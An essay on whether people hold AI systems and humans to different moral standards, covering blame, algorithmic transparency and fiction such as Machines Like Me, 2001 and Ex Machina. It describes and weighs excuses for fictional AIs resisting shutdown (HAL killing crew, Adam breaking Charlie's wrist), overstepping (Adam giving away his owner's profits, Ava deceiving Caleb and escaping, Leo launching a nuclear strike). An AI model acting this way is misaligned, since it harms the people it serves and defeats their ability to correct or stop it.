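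Design alone doesn't exempt a machine from moral responsibility, though. Parents and armies deliberately shape people's characters, and adults are still responsible for what they do. Ownership doesn't exempt it either, since enslaved people were legally property and were still moral agents. The tool view therefore also depends on the machine being unable to understand a moral demand. If engineers built a machine that could understand one, Bryson's argument would be a good reason to regret building it, but not obviously a reason to deny that it was a moral agent.

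Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that something without a mind can still be a source of moral action. On their account, an agent responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so, and it is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm. They distinguish accountability, which applies to whatever causes a harm, from responsibility, which involves mental states and makes praise and blame fitting. People can therefore correct, disconnect or delete a harmful program without blaming it.

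Adults treat toddlers similarly. When one pushes another off a slide, they step in and teach him not to do it again, but they don't think he is wicked. A critic could then ask what calling a program "moral" adds to calling it dangerous. Part of the answer is that the moral label lets people evaluate what the program did even when no human intended it. *Asymmetric Communication* raises a different problem with Floridi's more recent idea of "agency without intelligence". According to the paper, this idea usefully describes how artificial agents function but leaves out how a language model's outputs acquire meaning and standing among people.

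David Gunkel doubts that any list of capacities can determine which beings count morally. In *The Machine Question* (2012), he argues that "consciousness" has no settled definition and that nobody can observe another being's mind directly. People show each other consideration without first inspecting one another's inner lives. Gunkel therefore looks at the relationship between the two parties instead of the properties of either. His account is largely about what people may owe to machines, but it could extend to blame. For example, it might make sense to blame a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year, but not a calculator.

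But a company can engineer a relationship by giving its chatbot a name and a warm manner, which creates both an attachment and a new target for complaints. People have also refused to treat those they mistreated as equals, and this did not lower the victims' moral standing. Relationships may be good evidence of what matters to people, but they can't be the only basis for moral standing.

### Fear, fatigue and time to think

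Another argument for leniency towards humans is that they act under pressure. A repairman with seconds to decide whether to divert a train may be frightened or exhausted, while a robot is neither. This difference bears on blame because fear and fatigue make it harder to do the right thing. But it doesn't apply to every human. A surgeon who has slept well can't plead fatigue, and a lorry driver who set out knowing he had been awake for twenty hours can't fully plead it either.

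Machines also have limits. Low sun can blind a camera, and a system may encounter something missing from its training data. If people excuse a human because he couldn't reasonably have done better at that moment, they should make a similar allowance for the machine. The engineers may still be at fault if they knew about the camera problem, just as the lorry driver is at fault for driving when he knew he was tired. In both cases the blame goes back to an earlier decision, but in the machine's case someone else made that decision.

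If we should expect more of the engineers' decision because they have time to think, especially when it becomes a standing rule, we should also expect more of other people who plan ahead. A hospital committee that spends months writing rules for sharing out ventilators ought to reason more carefully than a nurse alone on a night shift. But this argument applies to planners, so it doesn't justify blaming a robot more for carrying out the engineers' plan, just as the committee's months of preparation don't justify blaming the nurse more for following its rules.

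For a system that learns from data, the argument applies to the engineers' decisions about which data to use, how to test the system and when to release it, because those are the ones they had time to consider.

### The costs of strict and lenient standards

A strict standard can do harm by delaying systems that would help people. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can fully explain its decisions. It accepted that this might delay some systems. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that such a requirement could keep AI out of the fields that could gain most from it, such as medicine and law.

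The harm done by delaying driverless cars depends on how much they would have improved without the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region and that driverless cars would kill 60. The regulator won't allow the cars until they would kill only 10, which takes five years. If the developers would otherwise have stopped improving the cars, waiting leads to 40 more deaths a year, or 200 in total. The safer cars then prevent 50 more deaths a year than the original driverless cars would have, so the strict standard makes up for the delay after four more years. If the developers would have improved the cars just as quickly while they were on the road, waiting leads to even more deaths and has no benefit. The comparison between 60 and 100 deaths is therefore not enough to show that the regulator is too strict.

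A lenient standard for machines can shield companies. If a taxi firm paid less for injuries caused by its software than for those caused by its drivers, it would have a reason to replace the drivers even if the software was more dangerous. But people can judge a machine leniently and still hold its maker responsible. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines and expected the developers to pay more.

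These arguments are about which rules to adopt, so they can't establish how much blame a machine deserves. Similarly, convicting an innocent man might deter crime, but it wouldn't make him guilty.

### Explaining a refused loan

Philosophers have argued about whether algorithms should have to meet a higher standard of transparency than humans. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan and she wants to know why. Zerilli and colleagues think critics of AI often demand a fuller answer from an algorithm than any loan officer could give.

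They first argue that people know little about why humans decide as they do. A loan officer may say that the applicant's income was too low when he was really put off by her clothes, and he may not realise this himself. Judges have to give reasons, but appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

Zerilli and colleagues then use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between design-level explanations, which describe how the parts of a system work together, and intentional explanations, which refer to beliefs, desires and reasons. People justify their decisions with intentional explanations, and nobody expects a judge to explain how her brain works. An algorithm can provide something similar by showing which facts counted most against a loan applicant, or what would have to change for her to get the loan. They argue that this kind of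 explanation should be enough from a machine if it is enough from a person.

They also answer two objections. The first is that a single algorithm may decide the fate of millions of people. They reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, so the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a human or an algorithm decides. The second is that nobody can punish an algorithm for its mistakes. They reply that penalties exist to counter bad motives, which an algorithm doesn't have.

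The main replies reject different steps of the argument:

| Step | Who rejects it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Human decisions are opaque too | Neither critic | |
| Intentional explanations are enough | Günther and Kasirzadeh | Some failures make sense only at the design level |
| Algorithms can provide such explanations | Günther and Kasirzadeh | Some systems use features that nobody can put into words |
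| If AI is as transparent as humans, it need not be more so | Hill | Its hidden processes may be more dangerous |

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who defend a double standard, discuss the 2018 crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 Max had pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor gave the wrong angle. The intentional explanation is that the system "believed" the plane was pointing too far up. This is true in a sense, but to prevent another crash, investigators had to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor.

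Zerilli and colleagues accept that there is reason to make any decision as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that this premise supports explaining more about an algorithm than about a brain, because people can often learn more about the algorithm's design and change it more easily.

This argument passes the consistency test because it also applies to humans wherever a design-level explanation is available. Günther and Kasirzadeh give the example of a neurological disorder that makes someone swear involuntarily. The disorder explains the swearing better than any supposed intention would. Humans and algorithms then fall under the same rule, which is to explain as much as is feasible. The rule requires more explanation of algorithms only where more is feasible. Its defenders call this a double standard, but it is a justified asymmetry because a relevant difference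 explains it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that no one can give intelligible reasons for what some systems do. A program that recognises dogs may rely on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. Engineers can build a simpler model of the program, but they can't be sure it is faithful to the original. That leaves only design-level explanations. These may not help the loan applicant much, since even a perfectly accurate list of numerical weights wouldn't tell her why the bank had refused her. The argument may better support keeping such systems out of loan decisions than demanding a description of how they work.

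In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that AI is as transparent as humans are, but argues that this doesn't mean we should treat them alike. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so even their hidden processes are fairly uniform and familiar. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. They could discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect, or carry out an instruction in a disastrous way that no human would choose. Hill then imagines humans who were as new, as varied and potentially as indifferent to human concerns as AI systems. He concludes that we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either, so his objection is to these traits rather than to machines as such.

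This reply is the most convincing because it builds the comparison with humans into the argument. But it depends on facts that may change. Copies of one model are more alike than any group of people, so the public could come to know a widely used model quite well. If the worry is what a system will do, long testing may also address it better than an explanation would. Zerilli and colleagues already recommend regular independent reviews for high-stakes decisions, whether humans or machines make them. Hill could answer that a system may pass every review and still fail in an untested situation.

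Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. This supports Zerilli's suspicion about where the higher standard comes from, but it doesn't settle the dispute either, because a standard can be sound even if people hold it for a bad reason.

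Language models have complicated the question since 2019 because they can generate explanations as fluent as a loan officer's. Keshet argues that reasons do not guide a model's outputs, which would make these explanations poor evidence of how the model reached a decision. Zerilli and colleagues would presumably reply that a loan officer's explanations can also be poor evidence of how the officer decided.

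### Less blame and more caution

Someone can consistently say that a machine deserves less blame than a human but needs stricter supervision, because the same fact can lower the blame for what an agent has done and be a reason for caution about what it will do next. For example, a driver who has his first epileptic seizure at the wheel and hits a parked car isn't to blame, because he had no warning and no control over the car. He should still stop driving for a while, because he could lose control again.

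A machine that can't understand why a pedestrian's life matters is in a similar position. It is not a fit target for resentment, and nobody can rely on conscience to guide it in situations its designers didn't foresee. People who blame it less than a human driver and watch it more closely are responding in both cases to its lack of understanding.

People would be inconsistent if they relied on opposite assumptions about AI. Suppose someone blames a robotaxi more than a human driver because a computer notices everything, then insists on a human supervisor because a computer misses things. As stated, these reasons contradict each other. But the car may well be better than a person at measuring distances and worse at predicting what a child is about to do. In that case, someone could reasonably expect more of it in judging distances and still want a human to watch it near a school.

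## How fiction exposes the double standard

Testing for a double standard requires comparing a machine with a human who resembles it in every relevant way. Such pairs are rare in real life, but novelists and filmmakers can invent them and have both characters do wrong in the same plot, so that the same audience judges both.

Psychologists also compare humans and machines that do the same thing, but their vignettes are very short. Participants in the first drone-strike study by Malle and colleagues needed about three and a half minutes for the whole task, including their written explanations. A novelist has hours to show a machine's reasons in detail and to make readers fond of a human character before they find out what she did. When the machine later does something they dislike, readers can notice that they have already forgiven the human for something as bad or worse.

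### A lie, a recording and a hammer

Ian McEwan's novel *Machines Like Me* (2019) takes place in an alternative 1982 in which Alan Turing is still alive and shops sell artificial humans. The narrator, Charlie, buys one called Adam for £86,000. Charlie and Adam both fall in love with Charlie's neighbour Miranda.

Miranda has kept secret that she lied in court to send Peter Gorringe to prison. Gorringe had raped her friend Mariam, who never reported it and later killed herself. In revenge, Miranda claimed that she was the one he had raped. After his release she admits this to him, while Adam records the conversation. Adam turns her in, Charlie destroys Adam with a hammer, and a court sentences Miranda to a year in prison.

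McEwan (2019), in a talk also titled *Machines Like Me*, said he wanted Adam's decisions to look severe but be "logical and ethically pure". He thought such a machine would give people great trouble if someone they loved took revenge for a good reason.

Miranda justifies the lie by saying that Gorringe would otherwise have gone free. Charlie accepts this, and because he narrates the novel, readers hear the story from someone who loves her. The Spectator's reviewer calls what she did an "earlier moral misdemeanour", a mild term for framing a man. The judge in the novel, by contrast, speaks of her "careful planning" and her sustained deception of the court. One reviewer's phrase is weak evidence of how readers in general respond, but it shows how minor the lie can seem to someone who sympathises with the liar.

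Adam justifies reporting her by arguing that revenge leads to social breakdown, so people have to accept what the law decides. He applies this to Gorringe too, and makes him give his name, address and date of birth and describe his crimes for the recording. Charlie and Miranda object that they hope to adopt Mark, a neglected little boy, and that her conviction could leave him in care. Adam replies that some principles matter more than anyone's particular needs.

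Reviewers seem less ready to accept Adam's reasons. The Independent's *Ian McEwan's Machines Like Me, review* asks whether his motive is "jealousy or justice". The subheading of Kidd's review, *Ian McEwan's Machines Like Me*, describes an AI that "fails to comprehend human stupidity". The suspicion of jealousy is fair, since readers would suspect a human rival of it too. It is harder to defend the claim that Adam doesn't understand people, because a human whistleblower who gave the same reasons might sound rigid, even cruel, but few would conclude that he didn't understand human beings. Miranda and Adam each send someone to prison who they think deserves it, though Miranda does so by lying.

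Adam has also made Charlie a fortune on the stock market. He returns the original stake, sets aside 40% for tax and gives the rest to a children's home, a hospital and other good causes, because they need it more. A human investment manager who did this with a client's profits would be a thief, so Charlie's anger doesn't have to come from prejudice against machines. But unlike an investment manager, Adam had been bought by his client, worked without pay and could not resign.

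Earlier in the book, Charlie reaches for the switch on Adam's neck that would shut him down. Adam grips his wrist hard enough to break it, then apologises. If a human did this, it would look like self-defence with too much force. A reader who doubts that Adam has a life to defend may instead see a dangerous fault.

Charlie justifies taking a hammer to Adam by saying that he bought him, so Adam was "mine to destroy". Hardly anyone would accept this about a being that thinks and feels, and Charlie doesn't seem to believe it fully, since he had earlier felt guilty for leaving Adam switched off too long. Readers may think he has a better excuse, because he had just lost his money and the woman he loved was facing prison. *A plunge into otherness* (Ferrari, 2022) argues that the trouble with Adam forces Charlie to think about his own values. It can also lead readers who have been making excuses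 for Charlie to think about theirs.

Turing, who meets Charlie near the end, gives the opposite verdicts. Kopka and Schaffeld (2020) point out in *Turing's Missing Algorithm* that he excuses Adam, because nobody knew how to design a machine that could cope with human self-deception, but condemns Charlie and hopes the law will one day treat such an attack as a serious crime. This could be a double standard in the machine's favour. If Adam is excused for failing to understand people, Charlie might also be excused for failing to understand Adam. Turing could answer that Charlie had plenty of evidence about what Adam was. He had lived with Adam, heard Adam say he was conscious, and wondered whether anyone had the right to buy and sell him.

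In the master's thesis *Robots as morally superior slaves across two literary case studies*, Ranebo (2023) interprets Adam as morally superior to both humans. This interpretation fits Adam's honesty better than his treatment of Mark. The adoption eventually goes through, but Adam could not have known it would when he put the boy's future at risk.

### HAL's secret

In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film by Stanley Kubrick and a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft. Mission planners have made HAL hide the purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts on duty, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole. After HAL makes an error, the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, and he kills Poole and three hibernating crew members. Clarke explains in the novel and its sequel, *2010*, that HAL broke down because he could not reconcile telling the truth with concealing it.

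The planners told HAL to keep a secret. A human officer given the same order could not use it to defend the killings, because officers routinely keep secrets without killing anyone. The order could help the defence only if it damaged the mind of whoever had to obey it.

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020, first published in the 1990s), the philosopher Daniel Dennett applies to HAL the excuses that people accept from one another. If the stress of the mission upset HAL's emotions, or something close enough to emotions, he deserves a verdict of diminished responsibility, as a human would. If his training left him unable to respond to reasons, he resembles a victim of brainwashing. He may also have acted in self-defence. Dennett argues that Bowman did not murder HAL by disconnecting him, because he removed the memory units without destroying them, which amounts to putting someone in a coma. But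 HAL may not have known that anyone could wake him.

Imagining a human officer in HAL's place makes it easier to see which killings each excuse applies to. An officer who wrongly believed that Poole and Bowman were about to kill him might have some excuse for killing Poole. The three sleeping crew members threatened nobody, so he could not claim self-defence for killing them. Dennett adds that HAL may have thought the mission would fail without him, but few people would accept this excuse from an officer who had killed three colleagues in their sleep. A breakdown is the best defence for either HAL or the officer, and it would shift some of the blame to the planners.

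Some viewers don't hold HAL to this standard. In Reactor's *HAL Is Not an Evil Robot* (2026), K.J. Khan argues that HAL has no true morality, only a mission to complete. A reader replied with passages from Clarke's novel in which HAL feels something like guilt about the deception. Khan conceded that HAL doesn't completely lack a moral compass, but she still didn't consider him a true moral agent, and wrote of the killings, "That'd be evil in a human". She judges HAL more leniently than a human because she thinks he lacks true moral agency, so whether this is a double standard depends on what HAL's mind is like. She and the reader could agree that only a true moral agent can be evil, and disagree only about whether HAL is one.

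Kubrick also lets viewers notice whom they sympathize with. Bowman disconnects HAL almost without a word, just as HAL had silently watched the crew die. The short online essay *2001: A Space Odyssey (1968)* describes this as human and computer trading places. HAL pleads for his life, and viewers who felt little when he killed the sleeping crew may feel sorry for him.

### A prisoner and a companion

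In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014), Nathan, the head of a technology company, keeps a humanoid robot called Ava locked in his house. He has already shut down earlier models, and he plans to replace her too. Ava persuades Caleb, an employee there to test her, to help her escape. She then kills Nathan with the help of another robot and leaves Caleb trapped inside.

If Ava in *Ex Machina* were a human woman, killing Nathan would look much more like self-defence, because he is her captor, he intends to wipe her mind, and she has nobody to call for help. Deceiving Caleb would also look excusable, at least until she knew whether she could trust him. But leaving him to die would still look inexcusable, because he had just helped to free her. Imagining Ava as human therefore does far more to excuse the killing than the abandonment, a difference that is easy to miss when people argue about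 whether she is the heroine or the villain.

Khan describes another possible reading, in which Ava only imitates a mind and her calculations never take Caleb's survival into account. She would then be no more to blame than a trap is. Most of the blame would fall on Nathan, who gave her the goal of escaping and designed her to manipulate Caleb.

In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun* (2021), a machine does most of the forgiving. Klara is an "Artificial Friend", a robot that a mother buys as a companion for her sick daughter, Josie. Klara finds excuses for people who are cold to her and is willing to leave if that would make Josie less lonely. The mother wants her to take Josie's place if the girl dies. Josie recovers, the family loses interest, and Klara ends up in a scrapyard, where she says she had the best home. Ranebo compares her to Christ and the people around her to sinners. The comparison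 is harsh on the mother, who is terrified of losing her child and later refuses to let a scientist use Klara for research.

The family gives Klara little credit for her sacrifices because they bought her to look after Josie. If a human au pair gave up as much, people would admire her or question her employers' behavior. Ishiguro also shows how readily readers can excuse a robot whose reasons they know. Klara sabotages a machine that pollutes the air, with help from Josie's father, because she believes the Sun will reward her by healing Josie. A newspaper in Klara's world could report this as vandalism by a malfunctioning robot, but readers hear about it from Klara, who narrates the book, and are likely to find it touching.

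Narration may itself have a large effect. Ranebo describes a study in which six of nine readers showed empathy with a torturer who told his own story. There was no evidence of empathy with the perpetrators in a different story, told by a narrator outside the events. Nine readers is a very small sample, and the texts differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason for caution with *Machines Like Me*. Charlie narrates the novel, so readers who side with him over Adam may do so because he is the narrator rather than because he is human.

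### From the cinema to the laboratory

In Gavin Hood's film *Eye in the Sky* (2015), which has no thinking machine in it, a drone pilot is about to fire a missile at terrorists preparing a suicide bombing when he sees a child enter the blast zone. He holds back, and an international argument follows about what to do.

When Malle and colleagues adapted this plot for their drone-strike vignettes, they made the pilot the central decision-maker, though they acknowledge that real command structures don't quite work this way. In some versions they replaced him with a machine, which let them compare how much people blamed each. Hood's audience all watched the same human pilot, so their reactions couldn't show such a difference. The film does, however, give viewers time to get to know the child, which a minute or two of reading does not.

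*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) used fiction to test AI models rather than people. It took difficult situations from science fiction, added better and worse decisions to the one in the story, and had the models choose between them. This differs from the work of Malle and colleagues, who kept the act the same and varied the agent.

Films seldom show a human and an AI committing the same act. The University of Edinburgh's *Human after all* (2021) discusses *Outside the Wire*, in which a drone pilot called Harp disobeys an order and fires a missile. He defends himself by saying there were 40 men on the ground and he saved 38. Later an AI officer, Leo, tries to launch a nuclear weapon at the United States to prevent future wars fought by machines like himself. Leo's reasoning is much like Harp's, but Harp's missile killed two people and Leo's would kill millions, so someone who forgives Harp and condemns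 Leo hasn't shown a double standard.

### Swapping the agents

Readers can apply roughly the same method as Malle and colleagues to any story. They first describe the act without saying who did it, such as giving the police proof that a friend lied in court. They write down what the agent knew and wanted, what else it could have done, and what duties it had. Then they imagine the other kind of agent, human or AI, in the same situation and ask whether the act is still as wrong, whether the agent deserves as much blame, and whether they would trust it afterwards. If an answer changes, they have to identify the difference between the agents that explains the change and check whether it would also matter between two humans.

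McEwan includes a comic version of the swap. Charlie and Adam visit Miranda's father, Maxfield, who is impressed by Adam's views on literature and takes him for her boyfriend and Charlie for the robot. Charlie had rephrased Maxfield's own words in reply, and Maxfield thought he was programmed to do so. If Maxfield had known that Charlie was human, he would presumably have put it down to nerves.

The table applies the method to the main acts in the novel. The last column contains predictions, which nobody has tested on readers.

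| In the novel | After the swap | What would probably change |
|---|---|---|
| Miranda lies in court to punish a rapist | An android who loved Mariam tells the same lie | Trust, because people would wonder whether other androids lie in court |
| Adam reports Miranda | A human lodger who loves her reports her | The explanation, which would be conscience or spite instead of a failure to understand people |
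| Adam gives away the profits | A human whom Charlie had bought gives them away | Blame, because few people would think the profits were Charlie's |
| Charlie destroys Adam | Charlie kills the lodger | Wrongness and blame, because this is plainly murder |

Some of these changes would be reasonable. Adam is one of 25 androids from the same manufacturer, so a lie by one would be some evidence about the rest, while Miranda's lie is very little evidence about her neighbours.

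The last swap is the hardest to do properly because it also changes what Charlie knows. He would be certain that a human lodger had feelings, but he is unsure about Adam. To preserve that uncertainty, we need a case in which a human victim may or may not be there. Suppose a demolition worker knocks down a building despite good reason to suspect that somebody is asleep inside. Most people would call that reckless, and they would blame him severely if somebody was inside. Recklessness may be a fairer description of what Charlie did than either his own claim to ownership or a charge of murder.

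Another difference remains after the swap. Ranebo notes that Adam's memories and identity survive the loss of his body because he has uploaded them. If so, the hammer did not kill him as it would have killed a lodger. Dennett draws a similar distinction between coma and death in his defence of Bowman.

### Minds that authors invent

Fiction writers usually settle whether a machine is conscious, a question that divides people about real machines. McEwan has Turing say that Adam knows he exists and that he feels. Clarke describes what goes on in HAL's mind, and Klara tells readers what goes on in hers. This makes it easier to imagine a human in the machine's place, because it removes the most obvious difference between the two. But these stories can only show what would follow if a machine had such a mind, and they are not evidence that any present system has one. Colella (2022), in *The Science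 of Fiction*, argues that McEwan comments usefully on "dishonest anthropomorphism", in which designers exploit people's habit of treating things as human, while also parading the idea of machine consciousness. *Ex Machina* may be a better guide to present systems, since Garland leaves open whether Ava feels anything.

Authors also choose the other facts. Kopka and Schaffeld, drawing on research by Stephen Cave and colleagues, explain that stories need conflict and so tend to exaggerate people's worries about AI. They add that novelists often prefer robots with human bodies, though systems spread over many computers are much more common. Readers can easily imagine a human in Adam's place, but a program that checks for fraud in a hundred banks at once has no obvious human counterpart.

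Stories may also make people more suspicious of machines. Reactor's *In the Battle of Man vs Machines, Are We the Baddies?* (2017) opens with a plot it presents as familiar, in which humans create intelligent life that kills them. People who have seen this plot many times might be quicker to treat one machine's wrongdoing as typical of all machines. A novel like Ishiguro's might have the opposite effect. Or stories may change very little, and people who already fear AI may prefer films that match their fears.

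No experiment described here settles whether stories change how people morally judge AI. In their first spillover study, Manoli and colleagues asked participants how often they came across AIs in stories and other media. The average was 2.11 on a scale from 0 (never) to 5 (daily), slightly below the 2.32 for direct interaction. Even if people who saw more of these stories were more suspicious of AI, this would not show whether the stories or the suspicion came first.

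A better test would randomly assign people to read about a hostile machine, a scrupulous machine or no machine. Weeks later, they would judge a human or a machine for the same act, in what looked like an unrelated study. Researchers could also rewrite a chapter of *Machines Like Me* with Adam as the narrator, to find out how much of readers' sympathy for Charlie comes from hearing his side.

The answer might soon change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), which concerns experiments about future technology, treats the risk that present findings may not apply in future settings as an essential problem. Someone who reads the novel today, after a morning talking to a chatbot, may judge Adam quite differently from the people who first read it in 2019.
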